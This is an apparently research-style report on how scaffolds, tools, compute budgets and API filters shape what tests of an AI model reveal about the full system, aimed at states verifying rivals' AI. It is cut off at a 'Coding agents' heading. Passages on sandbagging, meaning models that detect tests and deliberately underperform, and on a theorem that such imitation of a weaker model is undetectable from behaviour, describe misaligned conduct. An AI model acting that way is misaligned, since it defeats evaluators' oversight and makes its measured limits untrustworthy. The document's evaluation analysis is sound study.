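# Scaffolds, tools and inference budgets: what a test of an AI model reveals about the full system

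## What an AI system contains besides its weights

An AI system consists of a trained model, a program that runs it, tools it can call, data it can look up, and computing power. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. A system's capabilities depend on these other components as well as on the model.

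This becomes a problem when one state wants to know what another state's AI can do. Suppose a verifying state receives a model from a tested state, but not the software that the tested state runs around it, or the tools, private databases or data centre. The verifying state can test the bare model, meaning the trained weights with only the software needed to produce output, or it can build its own substitutes for what is missing. But it wants to know about the full system, meaning the model together with everything its owner uses with it. A more cooperative version of this already happens. The American developer Anthropic provided its model Mythos Preview to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on tests of that model. It remains an open question whether tests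 of the model alone can set an upper limit on what the full system can do.

### Weights, tokens and context

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights over enormous amounts of text, and afterwards they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. The weights are stored as a set of files, which a state can copy onto disks and hand over. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download these files.

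The model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as integers. Software converts text into a sequence of these integers, and the model takes the sequence and produces more of them, one at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and the computing power it uses is called inference compute. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that a single inference call can handle, including both input and output.

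The weights do not change from one call to the next, so the model by itself carries nothing over from earlier calls. Anything it is to take into account must be in the context, the tokens it receives for that call. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, puts those tokens there. According to *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, a scaffold includes a system prompt (fixed text at the start of every call), code that routes the model's tool requests, code that extracts a final answer from the output, and supporting infrastructure.

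A tool is anything outside the weights that the model can call, such as a search engine, a simulator, another model, or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Retrieval means fetching documents or data and placing them in the model's input. The scaffold can do this before the first call, or the model can request documents while it works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls retrieval at the model's request "just in time". The agent holds only file paths, stored queries or links, and loads the contents when it needs them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both methods. It reads a file of standing instructions at the start and searches for everything else.

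Some writers count tools as part of the scaffold. This report separates them because a competent verifying state can write its own scaffold but may have no way to obtain a rival's classified simulator or laboratory records.

### One pass through the simplest loop

Most current agents build on a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced, in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how such a loop runs on a small job in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software.

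1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder, and the user's request.
2. The model generates some reasoning about how to begin, followed by a request to run the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
3. So far the model has only produced text. The scaffold now reads the request, runs the command on the computer and collects the output.
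4. The scaffold appends the reasoning, the request and the output to the prompt, and calls the model again.

On a later pass the model might request a list of the source folders, and on another a command that writes the diagram into the file. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user that contains no tool request. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Yao and colleagues give the loop a formal description, and it shows where the weights end. At step $t$ the agent has a context

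$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation from the environment and each $a$ an action. It picks its next action according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a probability for each possible action given the context. ReAct enlarges the set of actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is a "thought". It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only joins the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and later steps can build on it.

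The model stayed frozen throughout the main experiments. The weights supply only $\pi$. The tools determine which outside actions the model can take and what observations come back, and the scaffold determines how much of the history the model receives on each call. A verifying state that has only the weights therefore has $\pi$ but must guess at the tools and scaffold.

The loop also uses up tokens quickly, because the scaffold resends the whole history on every pass. If each pass adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt is 200,000 tokens long, which would fill the smallest context window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues compared. Over the hundred calls, the model has read about 10 million tokens. Providers can reuse much of the computation from earlier calls, so the computation needed grows more slowly than the token count. Evaluators usually set a token budget, a cap on what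 the model may read and write in one attempt at a task. The budgets McFadyen and colleagues used cover input, output and reasoning tokens, so a budget can be many millions of tokens even when the context window is only 200,000.

### More roles, and a way past the window

A scaffold can call the same model several times with different instructions, giving each call a separate role. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, describes a design with a planner, an actor and a rater. The planner writes a short list of next steps and is told not to call tools or attempt an answer. The actor carries out the plan with a shell, a Python interpreter, web search and a text editor, then submits a result. The rater judges whether the result answers the question in the required format. If it does not, the rater gives a short reason, which the planner uses to revise the plan. On the README job, a rater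 could catch a diagram that leaves out half the program, while a plain ReAct loop would catch this error only if the model happened to check its own work.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, uses a scaffold called Triframe that does the rating earlier. Before each action, an adviser proposes a strategy, several actors suggest possible actions in parallel, and several raters compare the suggestions. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated one. In Claude Code, the main agent runs a simple loop but can start subagents, which are further copies with their own contexts, to search code or plan next steps. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and return a summary of one or two thousand, according to Anthropic, so the main agent's context stays short.

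None of this removes the limit of the context window. Scaffolds usually handle long tasks through compaction. When the history nears some threshold, the scaffold replaces earlier turns with a summary and the agent continues from there. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold at 130,000 tokens and had the model write the summary. Claude Code keeps the summary plus the five files the agent opened most recently. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) lists compaction alongside two alternatives. One is to clear out old tool results. The other is memory, which in most agents means notes that the agent saves outside the window and reads again later.

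Compaction loses information, so how well it works depends on what the scaffold keeps. A detail that seems irrelevant in the first hour of a task may matter in the sixth. Two scaffolds with the same model, tools and budget can produce different results solely because they keep different information.

### Serial and parallel compute

Extra inference compute can go into one long attempt or into many separate ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls these serial and parallel allocation. A budget of 10 million tokens allows either one attempt of that length, in which the agent can explore, notice mistakes and fix them, or ten attempts of 1 million tokens, each starting from scratch. Systems often combine the two. Triframe, for example, samples several candidate actions in parallel within a single long attempt.

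The arithmetic of parallel attempts is simple. If a model solves a particular task with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the formula gives about 65 percent. Because $p$ applies to a single task, using an average over a whole benchmark will overstate the gain: tasks on which $p$ is zero stay unsolved however often the model tries. A correct answer among ten is also of little use to an owner who cannot identify it, so the system needs an answer checker, a procedure for determining whether a proposed solution is correct. For software, automated tests often serve this purpose. Where no checker exists, the system can take the model's most common answer, although this fails when that answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues used such a vote in one of their comparison methods, sampling 21 lines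 of reasoning for each question and taking the majority answer.

A checker helps serial attempts too. McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. After each submission, they told the model whether its answer was correct in one condition, and only that its answer had been saved in the other.

### Elicitation and the time horizon

Elicitation means choosing prompts, scaffolds, tools and budgets so that a model shows the most it can do. It takes skilled labour. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and put less effort into the other models in the same study. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measured and what better elicitation would have obtained from the same weights. Nobody observes this gap directly, because the evaluator did not do the better elicitation.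 A failure is therefore much harder to interpret than a success, which shows at least what the system can do.

Because results depend on the inference budget, AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots performance against inference compute, instead of a single score. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, evaluators collect tasks, find or estimate the human completion time for each, run the model on all of them, and fit an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. AISI's 80% time horizon is the human completion time at which that curve gives the model an 80 percent chance of success. A 50 percent threshold is also common and gives the same model a longer horizon. The model's own running time can be different, so an agent with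 a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. A measured horizon describes the model together with the scaffold and token budget used in the test.

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may then deliberately understate their abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls this sandbagging and lists it among the problems that evaluation research has to solve. Sandbagging differs from the effect of a poor scaffold, which holds back a model that is performing as well as it can. It can spoil a test even when the scaffold is excellent and the budget is generous, and detecting it takes separate methods.

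### What comes with the weights and what comes with an API

An evaluator usually either obtains a foreign model's weights and runs them on its own computers, or sends requests through an API, an interface to a model that runs on the provider's machines.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor can have. *Black-box* access means sending inputs and studying outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights, the activations (the values inside the network as it runs), the gradients (how a change in each weight would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune. *Grey-box* access is anything in between. *Outside-the-box* access includes source code, documentation and deployment details, and an auditor can have full white-box access without any of these.

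*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on the investigation of AI incidents, uses "grey-box" in nearly the reverse sense, for access to the system prompts, retrieval stores, tool-call records and orchestration settings without the weights. A verifying state that has only the weights lacks all of this material.

| Part of the full system | Evaluator with the weights | Evaluator with an API |
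|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can copy, inspect and fine-tune them | Cannot see them; may be able to fine-tune if the provider allows it |
| System prompt | Writes its own | Writes some of it; the provider may add more |
| Scaffold | Builds its own | Builds its own, plus functions on the provider's servers |
| Tools | Supplies its own | Supplies its own, plus any the provider hosts |
| Owner's private data | Absent | Absent unless the provider connects it |
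| Inference compute | Limited by its own chips | Limited by the provider's quotas and prices |

An API can include parts of the owner's system that a set of weights does not. The OpenAI interface that Codex uses offers web search and performs compaction on the server. Bolin explains that the server also sets the order of the opening parts of the prompt and controls the content of the system message. In his example, the API returns the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block, and the compacted history also contains an encrypted item. An outside evaluator can pass these encrypted items back to the server but cannot read them. Safety filters may also block answers that the model could give, although a provider can switch them off for testers.

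An evaluator can get better access to a model without learning more about its scaffold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate things for a company to grant. At the minimal level of disclosure in its scheme, the company shares the system prompt and the model's permissions and tools. It adds inference settings at the middle level and the scaffold's architecture only at the most comprehensive level, partly because companies regard that architecture as valuable intellectual property. A rival state would presumably guard it even more closely.

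Fine-tuning is further training, so it changes the weights and produces a different bare model. If the tested state fine-tunes its model after handing over a copy, the verifying state has tested the wrong model. That is a real danger, but a separate one from missing tools or a missing scaffold. The distinction between model and scaffold is less clear when developers train a model to work with a particular scaffold. METR considers it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, is much better at using the Codex scaffold than GPT-5 is. A verifying state could therefore have the right weights and still run them in a scaffold that suits them badly.

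## What testing a model can and cannot prove about its limits

When a model fails a test, the fault may lie in its weights or in whatever the evaluator built around them. Some notation helps to keep these apart. For a given task, let

$$C(w, s, t, b)$$

be the probability that a system with weights $w$, scaffold $s$, tools and data $t$, and inference budget $b$ completes the task. An evaluator chooses one set-up $(s_0, t_0, b_0)$ and estimates $C(w, s_0, t_0, b_0)$. The verifying state would like to know the best that the owner can achieve,

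$$C^* = \max_{(s,t,b) \in O} C(w, s, t, b),$$

where $O$ contains every set-up the owner might use.

If the evaluator's set-up is in $O$, then $C^*$ is at least as high as the rate in the test, so a success gives a lower bound. This condition normally holds, because the owner can surely write a scaffold as good as one an outsider wrote in three weeks. It fails only if the evaluator supplied something the owner lacks. An upper bound is much harder to establish, because the evaluator has to show that $C$ stays below some level for every member of $O$, after trying perhaps five of them and without a list of the rest.

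Published scores are rarely documented in this much detail. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every score is an inference about capability and rests on a theory of capability that evaluators usually leave unstated. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, treat a model's success probability as a property of the whole test procedure, so changing the token cap, the prompt or the scoring program changes what the evaluator is measuring.

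*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" in a different sense, to mean the most that an agent can achieve under favourable conditions. The paper recommends small tests in which a person steps in when the agent hits a CAPTCHA, a policy refusal or a broken server. Such tests are useful because an agent's average over hundreds of unattended runs can be far below its best. But even the best result anyone has found is still a lower bound on $C^*$, though a higher one than the average.

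### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the standard statement of the pessimistic view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that success on a test proves a capability but deny that failure is strong evidence against one. They argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its best, and that fine-tuning, better scaffolds and new prompting methods have often enabled models to do tasks they had previously failed. Their main example is Project Naptime, a scaffold with which GPT-4 Turbo exploited most of the software flaws it had failed to exploit in an earlier test.

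Models can learn new skills from material in their context, without any change to their weights. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may therefore learn the missing skills while it works, and an evaluator who tested the parts separately would have called it safe.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers demonstrated how much it gained from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Anyone who tested GPT-3 during those months could have met the standards of the time and still underestimated it.

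The argument makes a logical claim, that failure in some set-ups does not exclude success in others, and an empirical one, that failures are weak evidence of a model's limits. Hardly anyone disputes the logical claim, which Mahran (2026) calls a commonplace in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. The empirical claim depends on how much untried scaffolds usually add. If twenty competent and quite different scaffolds all produced about the same score, the twenty-first probably would too, and a failure would then be decent evidence. Barnett and Thiergart show that large jumps happen but do not estimate how often.

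Barnett and Thiergart also qualify their conclusion in two places, one of which concerns misuse. To judge whether criminals could do harm with a model, an evaluator only needs to consider what those criminals could get it to do, and a good team with generous access might get more out of it than they could. For example, the team might be allowed to fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. This reasoning applies only while the criminals lack the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but doubt they can outperform nation-states, whose abilities are classified.

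This is a problem for a verifying state, because it would have to outperform the developer itself. The tested state has the same weights, knows how it trained them, and may have trained the model to work with its own scaffold. Shevlane and colleagues say that nothing can replace a developer's internal evaluations, since its researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than an API allows. Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving auditors everything the developer has, including its best scaffolds. A company might agree to that, but a rival government has little reason to.

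The other qualification is that future models may rely less on scaffolds and special tools, which would make their capabilities easier to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart called this very uncertain, and the evidence since then is mixed. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had finished the game Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, in a minimal scaffold. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. In another game, Slay the Spire, however, a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved the older Opus 4.8's, so a test without the memory would have underestimated Fable 5 by more.

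The argument so far assumes that the model does its best. Mahran drops that assumption. The theory describes an evaluator and a model by the distinctions that each can draw between inputs. A model that draws all of the evaluator's distinctions, and some finer ones, can ignore the finer ones and answer as a weaker model would. Mahran proves that an evaluator who observes only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation of this kind, even by pressing the model harder. The theorem does not show that any actual model can compute such an imitation, but it does mean that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

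### Rare successes and repeated attempts

Even with a cooperative model and a fixed set-up, a run of failures leaves room for a surprising amount of success. Suppose the model has probability $p$ of completing a task on each independent attempt. All $n$ of an evaluator's trials will then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

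$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no successes in $n = 100$ trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate $p$ is 2.95 percent. If $p$ were higher, more than 95 percent of such tests would produce at least one success.

Now let the owner make $k$ attempts. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, and substituting the limit on $p$ gives

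$$1 - (1-p)^k = 1 - 0.05^{k/n}.$$

| Owner's attempts after 100 failed trials | Highest chance of success that the test allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | Near certainty |

These figures are the worst case consistent with the test. The true $p$ may be zero, in which case the owner will never succeed. But 100 failures cannot distinguish a $p$ of zero from a $p$ of 2 percent, and at 2 percent, an owner who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

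The formula depends only on the ratio $k/n$, so the number of trials the evaluator needs grows in proportion to the number of attempts the owner might make. To hold the owner's chance of success below 5 percent, the evaluator needs about 58 failed trials for each of those attempts. For 1,000 attempts, that is roughly 58,000 trials of a single task. If each trial uses 10 million tokens, the total is more than 500 billion tokens.

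Single-attempt scores can rank two models in the wrong order. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three tasks. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, the other with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per task, the first model would solve an average of 53 percent of the tasks and the second 13 percent. With 100 attempts per task, the first would solve, on average, about 70 percent and the second nearly all of them.

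Singh and Singh prove that an evaluator cannot, in general, make up for few attempts per task by using more tasks. In their model, each task has its own success probability, drawn from an unknown distribution. If the evaluator makes $n$ attempts per task, the results determine the success rate for up to $n$ attempts. For any larger number of attempts, there are always two distributions that produce the same test results but differ in how many tasks the owner would eventually solve. With 16 attempts per task, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries looks almost exactly like one it never solves, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not distinguish the two.

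Singh and Singh tested how much this matters in practice, using public records of Llama-3-70B attempting 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. Based on the full records, about 3.1 percent of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with perfect statistics from 16 attempts per problem could only have placed that share between 0.003 and 7.6 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1 and 3.2 percent. The uncertainty can shrink quickly, but how quickly depends on how the difficult problems are spread, which the evaluator does not know beforehand.

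Researchers have tried to get around this by forecasting. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to about 100 attempts per problem to predict success over as many as 1,000. Such predictions depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of problem difficulty. Singh and Singh fitted one common shape, the Beta-Binomial, to results on a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast underestimated the share left unsolved by a factor of at least 85.

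*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examines the probabilities that a model assigns to particular outputs, so the evaluator need not wait for those outputs to appear. The method successfully forecast how often queries about 19 substances would be likely to draw out specific harmful content, even when no such query had come up in the test. But the evaluator has to know which words to look for, and no list of such words exists for a long task with thousands of possible routes to success.

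### Checkers and independence

The table above describes a real threat only if the owner can check the model's answers. Someone looking for a software flaw can run each candidate exploit on a private copy, so 999 failures waste only computing power, but a plan for a military campaign can't be tested this way. Repeated attempts also don't help much when a failure has consequences, as when a clumsy intrusion alerts a network's defenders. For tasks like these, the chance of success on one attempt is closer to what the verifying state needs to know.

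The arithmetic also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states this condition for its own repeated-attempt statistics and adds that the set-up must stay fixed. Real attempts are often not independent. If a model fails because of a false assumption about some piece of software, it may fail a thousand times for the same reason, and the formula then exaggerates how much the owner gains by trying again.

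The same dependence weakens the evaluator's evidence. A hundred trials in a scaffold that cuts off long outputs all share that restriction, so they limit $p$ for that scaffold but not the owner's $p$. An owner can also keep notes on what went wrong and use them in the next attempt, so that $p$ rises over successive attempts. The formula for independent attempts then underestimates the chance of success, and a determined owner could exceed even the alarming figures in the table.

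### When a tool contains another model

A scaffold is limited by what the weights can contribute, but tools are not, because a tool can itself be a capable model. If the tools $t$ include a system with weights $w'$ that can complete the task, the scaffold only needs to pass the task to that system and return its answer. $C(w, s, t, b)$ will be about as high as that system's success rate for almost any $w$. The verifying state could then test $w$ perfectly and learn almost nothing about the full system.

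In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with different sets of tools while keeping its weights the same. The test used Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many disciplines. The model scored 3.2 percent alone and 4.7 percent with web search and a code interpreter. When they added GPT-5 and several other models to its tools, the score rose to 30.6 percent, not far below the 35.1 percent that GPT-5 reached with search and code. When they replaced those models with a set that included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, the score fell to 12.6 percent.

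The coordinating model's weights still affect how well a system uses its pool. GPT-5, given the first pool, scored only 21.2 percent because it handed most of its work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. A version of Qwen3-8B that Su and colleagues had trained to delegate reached 37.1 percent, slightly above GPT-5's best result. Testing the small model alone, however, would have given no hint of a score above 30 percent.

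This arrangement is already a commercial product. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that lets a cheap model consult a stronger one. The stronger model reads the shared context and returns a short plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, but never calls tools. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the small model Haiku scored 19.7 percent alone and 41.2 percent with Opus as its adviser.

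A tested state could therefore honestly hand over a modest model as the one that runs its system, even though that model can call a much stronger one through a tool. To set an upper limit on the full system's capabilities, the verifying state would need to know about every model that the first one can reach. It would also need to repeat the check over time, because, as Shevlane and colleagues noted, a model might use later models as tools. A limit that was accurate one year could therefore be wrong the next, even if nobody had changed the first model's weights.

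### How weights and an API differ as evidence

An evaluator who has the model's weights can write as many scaffolds as time allows and run as many trials as its own chips can handle, which matters when enough statistical evidence requires 58,000 trials. It can fine-tune the model to stop it refusing. It can also keep the weights and repeat the tests a year later with better scaffolds. The model's owner cannot observe the tests, slow them down or quietly substitute another model. If the model still fails, the remaining explanations are a real limit, poor elicitation or sandbagging.

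When a model is tested through an API, the provider's own systems can also affect the result, and can even hide a capability completely. Anthropic sold the model it launched in June 2026 under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model, went to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that intercept requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, but Fable 5 made no progress on cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran in a mode that blocked such requests outright.

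An outsider who tested the public model in that mode, and did not try to get past the classifiers, would have recorded a series of zero scores for some of the most capable weights in existence. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again describes two configurations of one model with different safeguards.

Fable 5 notified users when a weaker model took over, but Anthropic originally planned to give no notice when it limited help with developing frontier AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the original documentation, which said that Fable 5 would still answer these requests but that hidden changes would make it less effective. The possible methods included rewriting the prompt and using steering vectors to shift the network's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

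Researchers protested, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the day after the launch that the company would make the safeguard visible. The 0.03 percent of requests affected is negligible for ordinary users, but a government testing whether a foreign model can speed up AI research would be sending exactly those requests. Anthropic had published what it was doing, which a state that wanted its model to look weak would not do.

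An API can also make a set of weights look stronger than it is. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* introduces a product, released in 2026, that customers call like a single model. Fugu is a language model trained to either answer a request itself or pass parts of it to a pool of models, which includes other companies' models and copies of Fugu. The service handles selection, delegation and checking internally. Sakana AI says that it can swap the models in the pool, so the system behind the API may change from one month to the next.

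API access and access to the weights provide different evidence about the full system. A success through an API shows that the provider has a system able to do the task, including any hosted tools and hidden models that a copy of the weights would lack. API tests are therefore good for setting lower bounds on what the system can do, but poor for setting upper bounds, since a failure may come from a filter, a cap or a routing rule. A failure with the weights is stronger evidence of a limit, but it concerns a system that the evaluator built.

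### Conditional bounds

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that governments seldom need to know what a model could do in every conceivable set-up. A conditional bound covers a stated set $A$ of scaffolds, tools and budgets:

$$C(w, s, t, b) \le c \quad \text{for every } (s, t, b) \in A.$$

A police force worried about fraudsters with a stolen credit card can choose a small $A$. Barnett and Thiergart's concession about misuse is a conditional bound, with $A$ limited to what the attackers can build. Between states, a useful bound would be something like "with a shell, a search engine and at most 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completes this task no more than one time in a hundred." That is reassuring only if the tested state's real system is in $A$ or is no better than something in $A$.

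| What the bound assumes | What would break it | Can the verifying state check it by testing the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator ran enough trials | Successes too rare to appear in the test | Yes |
| The evaluator found nearly the best scaffold in $A$ | A better design that nobody tried | Partly |
| The model did its best | Sandbagging | Partly |
| The test tasks resemble the real ones | Real work that allows approaches the test ruled out | Partly |
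| The owner uses these weights | Later fine-tuning | No |
| The owner's scaffold is no better than those in $A$ | A private scaffold that the model was trained to use | No |
| The owner's tools and data are no better than those in $A$ | Secret records, or a stronger model behind a tool | No |
| The owner stays within the stated budget and number of attempts | A larger data centre than expected | No |

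The verifying state can address much of the upper half of the table by spending money. It can hire several teams to write scaffolds independently and compare their results. It can also raise the inference budget and check whether capability levels off. If the best scaffold far outperforms the second best, or capability is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has little reason to think it has found the top of $A$. Some evaluators also add a safety margin for the elicitation they did not do, though the size of that margin is an estimate.

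Testing doesn't help with the lower half of the table, because those rows describe the tested state. The inference budget is probably the easiest of them to limit from outside, since large-scale inference needs chips and electricity, which are hard to hide completely. A scaffold is a set of text files, which is easier to hide. A conditional bound that rests mainly on the budget is therefore more believable than one that assumes the owner has no better software, but it must also cover every scaffold and tool the owner could run on those chips.

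The bound can also go out of date, because $A$ includes only set-ups known at the time of the tests. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3 would have exceeded a careful bound set earlier, without any change to its weights or any new hardware. A state that relies on a conditional bound has to repeat the tests as new scaffolds and models appear, which it can do only if it has kept the weights.

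## Experiments that run the same model in different scaffolds

Researchers estimate how much an untried scaffold might add by keeping the model's weights fixed, changing the scaffold and comparing success rates. Ideally they also keep the tools and the budget fixed, but often they don't. The results range from no detectable difference to success on nearly every task the model had failed before.

### Two early results

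Project Naptime is the best-known example of a scaffold having a large effect. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which models exploit software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows (flaws that let data spill past the memory set aside for it). Barnett and Thiergart report that in Naptime's scaffold the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when it had several attempts. The scaffold accounts for the rise from 5 to 71 percent, a factor of about fourteen that an evaluator would have missed by stopping at the 5 percent result. The rise from 71 to 100 percent came from the repeated attempts.

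In 2024, METR found that changing the scaffold had a much smaller effect on 195 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and question answering. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 had a success rate of 5 percent, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 had 30 percent. The difference came from post-training, which turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the rate from 30 to 38 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

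Post-training changes the weights, so a verifying state that receives the finished model also gets most of this improvement. If the tested state handed over the model as it was before post-training, the tests would miss nearly all of the improvement.

METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. It is apparently easier to hurt performance with a poor scaffold than to improve it with a clever one. However, METR tried only a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API.

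### Starace's comparison on GAIA

Starace ran the most detailed test on general-assistant work, and published the design and predictions before collecting data. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models each attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times per question, in three scaffolds. Two of these were the plain ReAct loop and the planner-actor-rater design. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model has no tools while it writes a plan, and a fresh call to the same model then carries out the plan.

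The design called for 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. Of the other 348, 314 ended because Anthropic's API began to return an error code that Anthropic's own client software could not read. All 314 involved Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Starace therefore analysed the data twice, first counting these 314 runs as failures and then leaving them out. The table gives Level 2 success rates without them. Its last three columns give the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

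| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Level 2 gap | Level 2 gap, faulty runs counted as failures | Level 1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 20 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 | 4 |

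Opus 4.7 has the largest gap in the experiment, 28 points if the faulty runs are left out and 14 if they count as failures. The true figure probably lies between the two. The fault occurred after the test software had deleted earlier tool calls from a crowded context, so it probably affected long runs on difficult questions more than others. Leaving the faulty runs out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is probably too optimistic.

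Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gaps between their best and worst scaffolds were 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. They did not fit it at Level 2, where the strongest model had the widest gap. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affect some models more than others, but the pattern did not follow strength. GPT-5.5 had only small gaps, and no two of its scaffolds differed by more than chance could explain. Those gaps may not be real, because the best of three noisy scores will exceed the worst even when the scaffolds are equally good.

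The ReAct scaffold had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. This is a serious weakness, because a comparison with ReAct measures the tools and the scaffold together. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only about 1 point at Level 2, well within the noise. So much of the 28-point difference could come from search working better than the browser. For other models, the order of the steps clearly mattered. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, and Gemini scored 11 points lower.

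Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, although the published plan called for it to be on. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do some of what a planning scaffold forces it to do, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. The answers to these questions are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

The structured scaffolds also used fewer tool calls. Averaged over the five models at Level 2, a run used 22 tool calls in ReAct, 9 in planner-actor-rater and 6 in planner-then-executor. After a tool error, runs still reached the right answer 38 percent of the time in ReAct, 57 percent in planner-actor-rater and 51 percent in planner-then-executor. An evaluator who picked ReAct because it is the standard baseline would have measured lower capability while using more tool calls.

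### Coding agents

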